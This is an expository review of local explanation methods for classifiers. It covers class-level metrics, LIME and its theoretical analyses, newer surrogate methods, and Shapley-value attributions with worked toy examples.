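# Explaining single classifier predictions: LIME, its rivals and class-level evaluation

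## Judging a classifier by totals, by class and by single prediction

A classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. It might label a film review "positive" or "negative", or a photograph "car" or "truck". Developers usually train a classifier on examples with known answers rather than write the sorting rule themselves. The resulting rule is made of thousands or even billions of numbers, which nobody can read as a list of reasons. Local explanation methods try to supply reasons afterwards, one prediction at a time, usually by identifying the parts of the input that mattered most. Researchers disagree about how far to trust those reasons and what they add to ordinary testing.

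Most classifiers compute a predicted probability, say 0.8 for "positive", and then use a decision threshold to turn it into a label. With the threshold at 0.5, a review at 0.8 is labeled positive and a review at 0.3 negative. Developers choose the threshold, and moving it can change many labels without changing the model.

### Three levels of analysis

*ConfusionFlow* (Hinterreiter, Ruch and colleagues, 2019), which presents a tool for watching classifiers learn, divides the analysis of a classifier's performance into three levels. The global level gives one score for a whole test set, most often accuracy, the share of all labels that are right. At the class level, developers compute measures for each class and a confusion matrix, a table that counts how many items of each true class received each predicted class. The instance level covers single inputs, such as one review, with its true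 label, its predicted label or probability, and any further clue to what went wrong. Class and global scores are sums over single predictions, so each higher level keeps less detail.

An invented test set of 1,000 film reviews, half of them positive, gives this confusion matrix:

| | Predicted positive | Predicted negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly positive | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Truly negative | 100 | 400 | 500 |
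| Total | 550 | 450 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is (450 + 400) / 1,000, or 85%. Recall is the share of a class that the classifier labels correctly. For positive reviews, it is 450 of 500, or 90%. Precision is the share of reviews given a label that actually belong to that class. Of the 550 reviews labelled positive, 450 are positive, so precision is 81.8%. For negative reviews, recall is 80% and precision is 88.9%. The classifier mistakes negative reviews for positive ones twice as often as the reverse. A classifier with 75 errors in each direction would also have 85% accuracy, so accuracy alone cannot distinguish the two.

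The more classes there are, the more detail an overall accuracy figure leaves out. Hinterreiter and colleagues compared an image classifier's results on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with its results on a newer test set built to resemble it. Accuracy was lower on the new set, and the confusion matrix showed that much of the drop came from one pair of classes. Relative to the size of each set, the classifier confused cars and trucks about twice as often on the new photographs, while most other pairs changed little. Recall for cars and precision for trucks were both poor, because every car labelled "truck" counts against both.

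A single score misleads most on rare classes. In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) trained a classifier to predict which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights a court case concerns. Only 41 of the 9,000 training cases and 5 of the 1,000 test cases involved Article 9, on freedom of religion. A program that never predicted Article 9 would be right about that article in 99.5% of the test cases, but its recall would be zero. Their own classifier's recall on the rare articles fell close to zero with a fixed threshold of 0.5, so they tuned a separate threshold for each article, between 0.05 and 0.95, on cases held out of training.

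### One table, different words

A confusion matrix depends only on true and predicted labels, so two text classifiers can have identical matrices while relying on different words to make their predictions.

Suppose that 550 of the 1,000 reviews contain the word "wonderful", and that 450 of these are positive, while the other 100 use the word sarcastically or about something other than the film. Suppose also that the same 550 reviews, and no others, contain the word "Blu-ray", because they all come from one shop's website. A classifier that predicts "positive" whenever a review contains "wonderful" and one that does so whenever a review contains "Blu-ray" would both produce the table above. They would give every review the same label, so comparing their predictions one by one would not separate them either. Only a review containing just one of the two words would distinguish them, and the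 test set has none. The second classifier would be close to useless outside the shop's website, because "Blu-ray" is a spurious feature, meaning one that predicts the label in the data at hand but has no real connection with the task.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) examines a classifier that separated newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy on messages kept out of training. The paper's explanation of one prediction gives weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The test messages came from the same collection, so the accuracy figure did not reveal the classifier's reliance on such words.

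Equally accurate models can also disagree when the dataset is not flawed. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks in pools of 100, identical except for random choices such as the starting weights. On CIFAR-10, the accuracies within a pool had a standard deviation of half a percentage point or less. Yet for up to about half of the test images, at least two of the near-equal models gave different labels. A single dissenting model was enough for an image to count. They also took pairs of models that gave the same label to the same input and compared which features seemed to matter to each. The features overlapped only partly, and on tabular data the overlap was generally lowest when the starting weights differed. Apicella and colleagues conclude only that the models associate the shared label with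 different features, which is some evidence that the models have different grounds for the label but does not prove that their inner workings differ.

Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024) report a similar result for text in *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*. They trained a French language model several times to tell news from opinion articles, changing only the random seed, which fixes the random choices in training. Accuracy stayed about the same, but the explanations varied.

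### What a local explanation is

A local explanation is an account of one prediction, or of the classifier's behaviour near one input. A global explanation covers how the model classifies any document. An explanation is post-hoc if it is produced after training, for a model that has no built-in way of explaining its predictions. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) describes local post-hoc methods as currently the most prominent way to get an explanation. Some of these methods are model-agnostic, meaning that they need only the model's inputs and outputs and so work on any classifier. Others need access to the network's internals.

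The most common form of explanation is a feature attribution, which gives each input feature a number for how much it contributed to the prediction. In text, the features are usually words. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, treat attribution as one narrow kind of explanation among several. Others include similar past examples, general rules, and descriptions of what input change would have changed the result.

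Giving each word a number sounds simpler than it is. Take a toy classifier for film reviews that responds to only two words, "not" and "bad", and labels a review positive when the probability is above 0.5:

| Words in the review | Probability of "positive" | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | Negative |
| "not" alone | 0.4 | Negative |
| "bad" alone | 0.1 | Negative |
| Both | 0.8 | Positive |

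The review to explain calls the film "not bad", and the effect of "bad" depends on whether "not" is also present. Adding "bad" to a review with neither word lowers the probability from 0.5 to 0.1, a change of −0.4. Adding it to a review that already has "not" raises the probability from 0.4 to 0.8, a change of +0.4. If the effects of the two words added up, "not" would subtract 0.1 and "bad" 0.4, giving the review a probability of 0.0 instead of 0.8. Methods that give "bad" a single number differ in how they handle this dependence.

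The attributions also depend on an earlier choice, that of the baseline. This is the reference input, or set of data, against which a method compares the prediction, and it defines what it means for a feature to be absent. The attributions divide up the difference between the two. If the baseline is the review with both words deleted, they add up to 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. If it is the average over the four cases, taken as equally common, they add up to 0.8 − 0.45 = 0.35, although the classifier is the same. Sarpong and Commey list several common baselines, including an input of all zeros, the average of the data, a random training example and, for images, a blurred copy. They conclude that no attribution method is free of such assumptions, and that researchers should publish the assumptions along with the numbers.

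### True to the model, convincing to the reader, true of the world

Because the toy has only four cases, anyone can check a claim about it. The claim "The word 'bad' always counts against a review" is false of this classifier, though most readers would accept it without checking. It is plausible but not faithful, in the terms Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) use in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model does.

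They argue that confusing an explanation's plausibility with its faithfulness is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge will act on it, wrongly believing that it shows how the model produced the prediction. This may be worse than having no explanation.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people whether an explanation looks right cannot measure faithfulness. People who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation, so those who do need it can only say whether it fits their own idea of the task. Measuring whether explanations help people work better does not measure faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong.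 Users would soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and do better at their task, even though the highlights are unrelated to how the model reached its answer. They admit the case is contrived, but it shows that usefulness and faithfulness need separate tests.

Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against demanding complete faithfulness. An explanation short enough to read leaves things out, so a determined critic will always find some input on which it fails. They therefore want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or region of inputs. That seems the right standard for most practical purposes, though they offer no formula for measuring the degree.

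A faithful explanation can still mislead someone who takes it for an account of the world. An accurate explanation of the "Blu-ray" classifier would include "Blu-ray", but that doesn't mean discs make people enjoy films. The mistake is obvious in this case, but in medicine or biology it often is not, and some methods are designed to reflect relationships in the data as well as the model. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a simple linear model on health-survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years. They gave the model four features, including age and waist circumference, and left out body mass index. They then computed attributions in two ways. The first method treats the features as unrelated to each other, and it gave body mass index no credit. The second uses the known features to estimate the missing ones, and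 it gave body mass index credit because the index correlates with features the model did use.

Chen and colleagues think each answer suits a different purpose. Someone refused a loan by a bank wants to know about the bank's model, so the attributions should be true to the model. A biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response cares little about any particular model and wants attributions that are true to the data. Chen and colleagues tested the second case using real gene measurements and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of the 1,000 genes. The attributions that accounted for the correlations ranked more of those 40 genes near the top.

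Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, hold that even a perfectly faithful explanation of a perfectly accurate model would not show how the world works. Good predictions show that the model's outputs match what happens, and faithfulness shows that the explanation matches the model. A claim about causes also requires evidence that the model reaches its outputs in the way nature does. On their view, explanations can still suggest hypotheses, provided that evidence from outside the model backs them up. The gene experiment is consistent with this view, because Chen and colleagues could score their rankings only by having chosen the 40 genes themselves. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) similarly argues that each of the many equally accurate models amounts to a different hypothesis about the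 data, so a perfect explanation of one need not describe the relationships in the data.

Researchers disagree about what to do with single predictions. Ribeiro and colleagues, whose method LIME is the best known in the field, hold that a simple model fitted around one input can explain the prediction for that input. Others prefer to divide credit for the prediction among the features by fixed rules, or to state conditions under which the prediction will stay the same. Some think people learn little from one explanation and would pool many, for instance by grouping a class's errors by their explanations. They would then read the result alongside the confusion matrix. The strongest critics would abandon post-hoc explanation and rely on models that people can read directly, or on more testing.

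## The view that a simple local model can explain a prediction

An explanation has to be true to the classifier and short enough for a person to understand. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that an explanation of a complex classifier's whole behaviour is unlikely to be both. The only completely faithful description is the classifier itself, and even a linear model becomes unreadable when hundreds of words carry weight in it. They propose explaining individual predictions instead. Someone who wants to know why a film review was classified as positive needs an account that holds for that review and others much like it. A complicated classifier may behave simply over so small a region.

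A local explanation can differ from a global one, because words that matter across a whole collection may not affect the prediction for a given review. *LIME* (2016), the blog post that accompanied the LIME paper, gives the example "I hate this movie". The classifier may respond to many words in other texts, but around this sentence probably only "hate" matters.

Ribeiro and colleagues also want one method that works on any classifier, including future ones. Developers could then compare the explanations of very different models before choosing one. They expect explanations to be useful because people can check them against what they already know. In their example, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and the explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can use medical knowledge to judge that list and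 decide whether to accept the prediction. To assess a whole model, Ribeiro and colleagues use a companion method, SP-LIME, to select a varied set of explanations rather than relying on one.

### How LIME works

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It produces a surrogate, a simple model fitted to imitate the classifier near one input. For a text, the procedure has six steps:

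1. List the distinct words of the text and mark each one 1, for present. This list is the interpretable representation. The classifier may work on something unreadable, such as long strings of numbers that stand for words, but the explanation will still be in words.
2. Make thousands of perturbations, which are altered copies of the text, by deleting words at random. A deleted word's mark changes from 1 to 0.
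3. Run the classifier on every perturbation and record its probability for the class in question. If there are several classes, each gets its own explanation.
4. Give each perturbation a weight with the proximity kernel, a function that yields larger weights for copies closer to the original.
5. Choose K words with Lasso, a form of linear regression that penalizes large coefficients and so sets many of them to exactly zero. Relaxing the penalty lets words in until there are K.
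6. Fit a linear model to those K words by weighted least squares. Its coefficients are the explanation.

In symbols, *f* is the classifier, *x* the input, and *g* a candidate surrogate from a family *G* of readable models. Each perturbation *z* has a list of zeros and ones, *z′*. The explanation is the surrogate that minimizes the sum of two terms:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

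The term Ω(g) measures how complex the surrogate is. For a linear model, Ribeiro and colleagues set it to zero for up to K words and to infinity beyond that. Finding the best K words exactly would take far too long, which is why they use Lasso as a shortcut. The term L is the weighted loss, a sum over all perturbations:

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

The weight πₓ(z) equals exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), where D is a distance and σ is the kernel width. A small σ makes the weights fall off quickly with distance. The loss also measures local fidelity, or how closely the surrogate's outputs match the classifier's on the perturbations.

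The framework allows small decision trees or lists of rules in place of linear models, but the paper's experiments use only linear ones, mostly with K between 6 and 10. Explanation time depends on the classifier's speed and the number of perturbations, not on the size of the dataset. With 5,000 perturbations, explaining one prediction of a random forest of 1,000 decision trees took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction of Inception, Google's large image network, took about ten minutes.

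### What changes between text, images and tables

LIME needs features that can be present or absent, and what counts as absent depends on the type of data. Three theoretical studies describe the default software in enough detail to compare how it handles text, images and tables of numbers: *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020), *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) and *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020).

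| | Text | Images | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feature is | A distinct word | A superpixel, a patch of similar pixels | A value's range, by default one of four holding equal shares of the data |
| Absent means | Every occurrence deleted | Patch filled with its own average colour | Value drawn from another range |
| Features changed | Any number, all equally likely | Each with probability 1/2 | Each with probability 3/4 |
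| Default number of perturbations | 5,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Weight with half the features changed | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.64 or 0.72 |
| Weight with all features changed | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.41 or 0.51 |

The weights follow from the published kernel formulas. The column for tabular data has two values because published accounts of the default kernel width differ slightly. With either width, the kernel is nearly flat. A perturbation with no feature in the same range as the original still has about half the weight of an exact copy, so "local" is a poor description of the default tabular version.

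The perturbations can also lie far from the input. An image with 72 superpixels will nearly always have between 24 and 48 of them blanked out, so LIME hardly ever tests an image that differs from the original in only a few places. For tabular data, LIME draws each feature separately and spreads the draws across the whole range of the data, so two features that always rise and fall together in real records vary independently in the perturbations.

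### The review that was "not bad"

The toy classifier for film reviews responds to only two words, so the perturbations of "not bad" come to just four, counting the original. Fitting a linear surrogate to the classifier's outputs for these four, with each perturbation counted once, gives different answers under different kernels:

| | Classifier | Surrogate, equal weights | Surrogate, weight halved per deleted word | Surrogate, LIME's default text kernel |
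|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both words | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| "not" alone | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| "bad" alone | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Neither | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.14 | −0.30 |
| Coefficient of "not" | | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Coefficient of "bad" | | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.40 |
| R-squared | | 0.36 | 0.59 | 1.00 |

With equal weights, a word's coefficient is the average output with the word minus the average output without it. For "not" that is (0.8 + 0.4)/2 − (0.1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.30. For "bad" it is (0.8 + 0.1)/2 − (0.4 + 0.5)/2 = 0. The classifier does use "bad", but the word raises the output when "not" is present and lowers it by the same amount when "not" is absent, so the two effects cancel. The surrogate reproduces only 36% of the variation in the classifier's outputs (R-squared = 0.36).

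If each deleted word halves a perturbation's weight, the four weights are 1, ½, ½ and ¼. This gives more weight to comparisons with the full review, where "bad" raises the prediction. The coefficient of "bad" rises to 0.13 and that of "not" to 0.43.

LIME's default text kernel gives the full review a weight of about 1, each one-word version about 0.50 and the empty review about 0.0003. The empty review practically drops out, which leaves three points and three numbers to fit (two coefficients and a constant), so the surrogate passes through all three points. Each coefficient is then the fall in probability from removing that word, which is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.70 for "not" and 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.40 for "bad". The LIME software samples the four perturbations unevenly, so its output would differ again.

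The kernel matters here because the two words interact and a linear surrogate has no interaction term. Some error is unavoidable, and the weights determine which perturbations it falls on. If the words' effects were additive, all three kernels would give the same coefficients. The R-squared is also less informative than it looks. It reaches 1.00 in the column where the surrogate is worst on the empty review, giving a "probability" of −0.30 against the true 0.50, because that review has negligible weight there.

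A LIME coefficient is therefore roughly the average amount by which a feature raises the classifier's output, over one set of perturbations with one set of weights. The word may not always push the output in that direction, and deleting it may not change the output by exactly that amount. The blog post *LIME* encourages readers to use coefficients to predict the effect of deletion. In its example, a classifier put the probability that a newsgroup message concerned atheism at 0.57, and two header words had coefficients of 0.14 and 0.12. According to the post, removing both words brings the probability close to 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31. This subtraction works when the words' effects add up. In the toy case with halved weights, the surrogate predicts that removing "not" lowers the probability to 0.28, but it actually falls to 0.10.

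Ribeiro and colleagues concede that some behaviour cannot be expressed in the chosen features. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of present and absent superpixels will explain it, since the tone is everywhere in the picture. The software makes this worse by filling each absent patch with the patch's own average colour, which preserves the tone. They also admit that a classifier may be strongly non-linear even close to the input, and then no faithful linear explanation may exist. They propose measuring how well the surrogate fits the perturbations and showing that figure to the user. A reader shown this figure would have been warned about the equal-weights explanation above, but not about the one with an R-squared of 1.00.

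### What the coefficients settle on

LIME's coefficients vary somewhat from run to run because it draws its perturbations at random. As the number of perturbations grows, the coefficients converge to fixed values, which can be calculated for simple classifiers. If LIME incorrectly explains a model that is easy to interpret, there is little reason to trust it on a deep network.

*Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020), the earliest such analysis, studied a simplified tabular LIME on linear models. The coefficients converge to multiples of the model's true slopes, but the multiples differ between features. Features that the model does not use get zero. For a model with slopes of 10 and −10, the coefficients were near 11.4 and −4.1. Changing the kernel width from 1 to 0.53 removed the second feature from the explanation, although the model depended on it as much as before.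 The paper also showed that the surrogate's output at the explained input generally differs from the classifier's, and that using more perturbations does not eliminate the difference.

*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, their follow-up on the default software, revises part of that result. With the default kernel, the width has no effect on LIME's coefficients for a linear model, so the feature vanished because of the simplified set-up. But the ranges can also make a feature vanish. A feature's coefficient is its slope times the result of taking its average value in the input's own range minus the mean of its averages in the other ranges.

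Suppose a feature is spread evenly from −10 to 10 and the input has the value 1. With the default four ranges, the input falls between 0 and 5, where the average is 2.5. The other three averages are −7.5, −2.5 and 7.5, with a mean of −0.83. The difference is 3.33, so the coefficient is 3.33 times the slope. With five ranges, the input falls between −2 and 2, where the average is 0. The others also average 0, so the coefficient is zero whatever the slope. In an experiment with ten such features, moving from four ranges to five brought every coefficient close to zero.

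Garreau and von Luxburg regard this as a defect, since a technical setting should not erase a feature that the model uses. The zero does make sense as a sign that the input's value is typical, and so moves the output neither up nor down relative to a baseline of other values. But few readers would interpret it that way, and nothing in the display indicates it.

Tabular LIME also gives the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, to any two inputs that fall in the same range on every feature. The classifier's predictions for those inputs can differ, so one surrogate cannot match both exactly. The kernel width matters again when the classifier is not linear. For a model trained on wine data, one coefficient changed sign as the width varied.

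Mardaoui and Garreau reached a similar conclusion for text. Their linear models scored each word by its frequency in the document, adjusted for how rare it is in the collection. With a very wide kernel, LIME's coefficient for a word is about 1.36 times the product of that score and the model's own coefficient, and experiments at the default width matched the formula well. They also tried a small decision tree that outputs 1 if a review contains "food", or contains both "about" and "everything". LIME gave all three words clearly positive coefficients, with the largest for "food", and gave the rest of the review values near zero. This fits the original paper's test, in which LIME recovered over 90% of the features that readable classifiers used. But when Mardaoui and Garreau explained another prediction, the word "came" had a negative coefficient at a kernel width of about 0.1 and a positive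 one above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the width.

Mardaoui and Garreau observed in their experiments that 5,000 perturbations are enough for a short review, but their theorem does not establish this. The number of perturbations the theorem requires grows with exp(10/ν²), where ν is the width in their version of the kernel. At the default width of 0.25, that factor is exp(160), or about 10 to the power of 69.

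In images, Garreau and Mardaoui found the same difference of averages that appears in the toy case with equal weights. If a classifier outputs 1 only when the whole of a particular shape is present, and the shape covers p superpixels, each superpixel gets a coefficient of about 1/2^(p − 1). For five superpixels that is 0.06, although blanking out any one of them would take the output from 1 to 0. The coefficients are small because the other four superpixels are rarely all intact in the same perturbation. A shape made of many parts therefore looks unimportant next to a single superpixel that decides the output alone.

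Together, these studies support part of Ribeiro and colleagues' case. LIME finds the right features on simple classifiers, which no one could assume in 2016. But the sizes of the coefficients, and sometimes their signs, depend on settings that have little to do with the classifier.

In *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, Burger (2026) examined where surrogates make their errors. Burger trained a small neural network to separate two interlocking half-moons of points, picked 50 inputs where it was almost undecided, and fitted a surrogate to random perturbations around each. The mean squared gap between the surrogate's probabilities and the network's was 0.0536 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.1094 close to the input. Only 4.3% of the perturbations fell that close, so the overall average obscured the larger error near the input being explained. These surrogates used no proximity kernel,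 which is meant to counter this problem, but LIME's default kernel for tabular data is so flat that the finding probably applies to LIME too.

Burger then ran LIME itself, without the division into ranges, on census records from 250 people. With LIME's own perturbations, the mean squared gap between the surrogate and the classifier on similar real records was 0.0172. It fell to 0.0064 when the perturbations were copies of real records close to the input. Shuffling the values within those copies, which breaks the links between features, left the gap almost unchanged at 0.0066 but changed the top feature in the explanation in 20% of cases, compared with 8% when a new set of copies was drawn without shuffling. Two surrogates can therefore imitate the classifier about equally well and still give different explanations.

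### Fitting the surrogate more closely

Many researchers accept local surrogates but blame LIME's poor fit on its sampling or its linear model. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) presents HF-LIME, which changes both. HF-LIME draws perturbations from a ball around the input and builds the kernel into the sampling probabilities, so it doesn't waste samples on distant points that would get little weight. It then fits a model made of straight pieces joined at bends, which can follow a curve and include interactions between features.

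Shrestha and colleagues compared the methods on five tabular datasets, three kinds of classifier and six kernel widths. HF-LIME's root mean squared error, which measures the typical gap between surrogate and classifier, was on average 64.8% lower than LIME's. In one of LIME's worst cases, a neural network for breast cancer data at the default width, LIME's error was 0.985 and HF-LIME's was 0.287. These errors are on a probability scale, so a surrogate that always predicted 0.5 would have an error of at most 0.5.

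Most of the improvement seems to come from the sampling. LEMON, a 2023 method by Collaris and colleagues that samples from the same kind of ball but keeps a linear surrogate, had already cut LIME's error by 47%. The test points also came from that kind of ball, which favors LEMON and HF-LIME over a method that samples across the whole dataset. Readers also don't see HF-LIME's more accurate nonlinear surrogate itself. They see one number per feature, the sum of the coefficients of all the pieces that involve it, and fidelity was measured for the full surrogate rather than for those sums.

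Khadka, Lei and colleagues (2025) argue in *ABLE* that LIME stays too close to the input. If the input lies far from the decision boundary, the surface where the classifier's label changes, nearly all its neighbours get the same label and reveal little about what separates the classes. ABLE, short for Adversarially Bracketed Local Explanation, instead finds pairs of points that bracket the boundary. It takes 150 points near the input and nudges each one just far enough to change its label, then nudges the result back until the original label returns. The two nudged points lie on opposite sides of the boundary, and ABLE fits its linear surrogate to all such pairs.

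For tables, Shrestha and colleagues' diagnosis is the more convincing of the two, because the kernel is flat and the sampling is wide. ABLE's results are still strong. In tests of three neural networks on each of six datasets, its best version had a mean R-squared of 0.906, against 0.502 for LIME, and some version of ABLE had the best score in 16 of the 18 cases. LIME's scores ranged from 0.026 to 0.946, so the default method's fit depends heavily on the model and data. These figures do not compare the methods on equal terms, because Khadka and colleagues scored each method on its own neighbourhood, and ABLE's was a small ball in which a smooth network is already close to linear. However, ABLE's fidelity hardly dropped when they made the ball five times wider.

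ABLE lacks some of LIME's advantages. Three of its four versions need access to the network's internals, and the one that works on any classifier had a lower mean R-squared, 0.831. ABLE's coefficients also describe what separates the classes at the nearest part of the decision boundary, whereas LIME's describe what changes the probability around the input. For a loan applicant whom a classifier approves with a probability of 0.99, ABLE would describe borderline applicants, who may have little in common with that applicant.

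## The view that an explanation should share out credit or state conditions

Two groups of researchers avoid LIME's arbitrary choice of kernel width. One group specifies the properties a fair set of scores must have, then uses the only scores that have them. The other replaces scores with conditions, such as words that are enough to keep the label or words whose removal changes it.

### Dividing a prediction by fixed rules

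The fair scores come from cooperative game theory, the study of players who earn a payoff together. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley showed how to split such a payoff according to what each player adds. In an explanation, the features are the players, and the payoff is the difference between the prediction and the baseline. A feature's contribution depends on which features are already present, so its Shapley value is its average contribution over every order in which the features could enter.

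The toy review "not bad" has two words and therefore two orders. With the empty review as the baseline, the probability of "positive" starts at 0.5 and ends at 0.8:

| Order of entry | Change when "not" enters | Change when "bad" enters |
|---|---|---|
| "not", then "bad" | 0.5 to 0.4, or −0.1 | 0.4 to 0.8, or +0.4 |
| "bad", then "not" | 0.1 to 0.8, or +0.7 | 0.5 to 0.1, or −0.4 |
| Average | +0.3 | 0 |

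So "not" gets 0.3 and "bad" gets exactly 0. For any number of features M, the formula is:

φᵢ = Σ over sets S without i of [ |S|! · (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The value function v(S) is the classifier's output when only the features in S are present. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before feature i.

Shapley values are the only attributions that satisfy four axioms, which *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) sets out as formulas. The values add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline (efficiency). Two features that add the same amount to every set of other features get the same value (symmetry). A feature that never adds anything gets zero (dummy). If a model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, each feature's value is the sum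 of its values in those two models (linearity).

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, connected this result to LIME. They pointed out that LIME and five other methods all explain a prediction with a constant plus one number per feature. They argue that only Shapley values, within that family, have three properties together. Local accuracy means that the constant and the numbers add up to the prediction. Missingness means that a feature absent from the input gets zero. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, that feature's number does not fall. Any other method in the family must break local accuracy or consistency. For example, the equal-weights surrogate for "not bad" breaks local accuracy because it gives the review 0.60 when the classifier gives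 it 0.80.

Lundberg and Lee named their method SHAP, for SHapley Additive exPlanations. They report user studies in which SHAP values matched people's intuitions better than rival methods' values did, but this is evidence only that the explanations are plausible.

The axioms suit some models better than others. In a linear model with independent features, a feature's Shapley value is its coefficient times the difference between its value and the average, which is about what most people would expect. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) argues that the values are far less informative when the features' effects are not additive. Its example is a model that multiplies independent features whose averages are all zero. Leaving out any one feature brings the expected output to zero, so every feature gets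 an equal share of the product. With two features at 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each feature gets 0.5, even though raising the second feature by 1 would add 10 to the output and raising the first by 1 would add only 0.1.

### SHAP as LIME with a different kernel

Using the Shapley formula directly means running the classifier on every subset of the features. For a text of 20 words, that is 1,048,576 queries. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's weighted regression gives the same values if it has no complexity penalty and uses this kernel:

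π(z′) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, k) · k · (M − k) ]

Here k is the number of features present in the perturbation, and C(M, k) is the number of possible perturbations with k features. The method is called Kernel SHAP. In a ten-word text, a perturbation that keeps one word or nine has a weight of 0.1, and one that keeps five has a weight of 0.0014. The full text and the empty text have infinite weight, so the surrogate must match the classifier exactly on both. LIME's default text kernel gives the empty text almost no weight.

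For "not bad", the surrogate has to give 0.8 with both words and 0.5 with neither. The two one-word reviews have equal weight, and the best remaining fit has coefficients of 0.3 for "not" and 0 for "bad", the values the formula gives. But this surrogate gives "not" alone a probability of 0.8 and "bad" alone 0.5, while the classifier gives 0.4 and 0.1. Kernel SHAP's surrogate is a way to calculate Shapley values, and it can imitate the classifier poorly on texts that keep only some of the words.

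With more than a handful of features, Kernel SHAP samples the perturbations, so its values are estimates. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) compared the SHAP software's values with exact ones on classifiers for which the exact values could be computed, and found that they essentially never matched and that the software's ranking of the features was also unreliable.

TreeSHAP removes this source of error for tree ensembles, which are classifiers made of many decision trees. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues published it in 2020, and *No Intelligence Without Statistics* (2025) credits it with making exact calculation efficient. It works through the branches of the trees, so its running time depends on their number and size and does not double with every added feature. However, it needs access to the trees and does not work on other kinds of classifier.

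### What stands in for an absent feature

Deleting a word from a text is easy, but a classifier for loan applications can't process an applicant with no age. The value function must therefore fill in the absent features, usually by averaging the output over values drawn from a dataset. Marginal sampling, also called interventional sampling, draws the absent features without regard to the present ones. Conditional sampling draws them only from cases that share the present features' values. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by the conditional average, but suggest simplifying the computation by treating the features as independent, which turns the conditional average into the marginal one. According to *Unifying local and global model explanations*, TreeSHAP also uses marginal sampling. Sarpong and Commey note that marginal and conditional sampling agree only when the features are independent.

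In the toy case, suppose that "not" and "bad" usually occur together: 40% of reviews have both words, 40% have neither, and 10% have each word alone. The average output is then 0.57. To find the value of "not" alone, marginal sampling includes "bad" half the time, because half of all reviews contain it, and the average is 0.60. Conditional sampling looks only at reviews that contain "not". Four in five of those also contain "bad", so the average is 0.72. The same calculation for "bad" gives 0.45 and 0.66. Together with the two baselines used earlier, this makes four sets of Shapley values for one prediction:

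| Baseline and sampling | "not" | "bad" | Total to divide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review with both words deleted | 0.300 | 0.000 | 0.30 |
| Average over the four cases, equally common | 0.250 | 0.100 | 0.35 |
| Words usually together, marginal sampling | 0.190 | 0.040 | 0.23 |
| Words usually together, conditional sampling | 0.145 | 0.085 | 0.23 |

Conditional sampling gives "bad" more than twice as much credit as marginal sampling does, partly because the presence of "bad" is evidence that "not" is also present. The same effect gave credit to body mass index in Chen and colleagues' health model.

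Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, conclude that this variety makes the uniqueness result meaningless. The axioms single out one set of values only after someone has chosen the value function, and different choices give very different results. Some choices give credit to features the model never uses. Sundararajan and Najmi recommend Baseline Shapley, which compares the input with a single reference input, as in the top row of the table, and they prove a uniqueness result for it.

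Marginal sampling has its own weakness: it creates combinations of feature values that never occur in the data. *shapr* (2025), which presents software for conditional Shapley values, warns that marginal values can mislead when features depend strongly on each other. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) gives an extreme example in which all the data lie on a ring in two dimensions. One feature's marginal SHAP value is zero at every point on the ring, although the function depends on that feature. Marginal sampling mixes the two coordinates into points off the ring, and the function's values there cancel the feature's effect. Constructing the example took an optimization program, so it is little evidence of how often this happens. It does show that a feature can matter to the function even when its SHAP values are zero on all the data.

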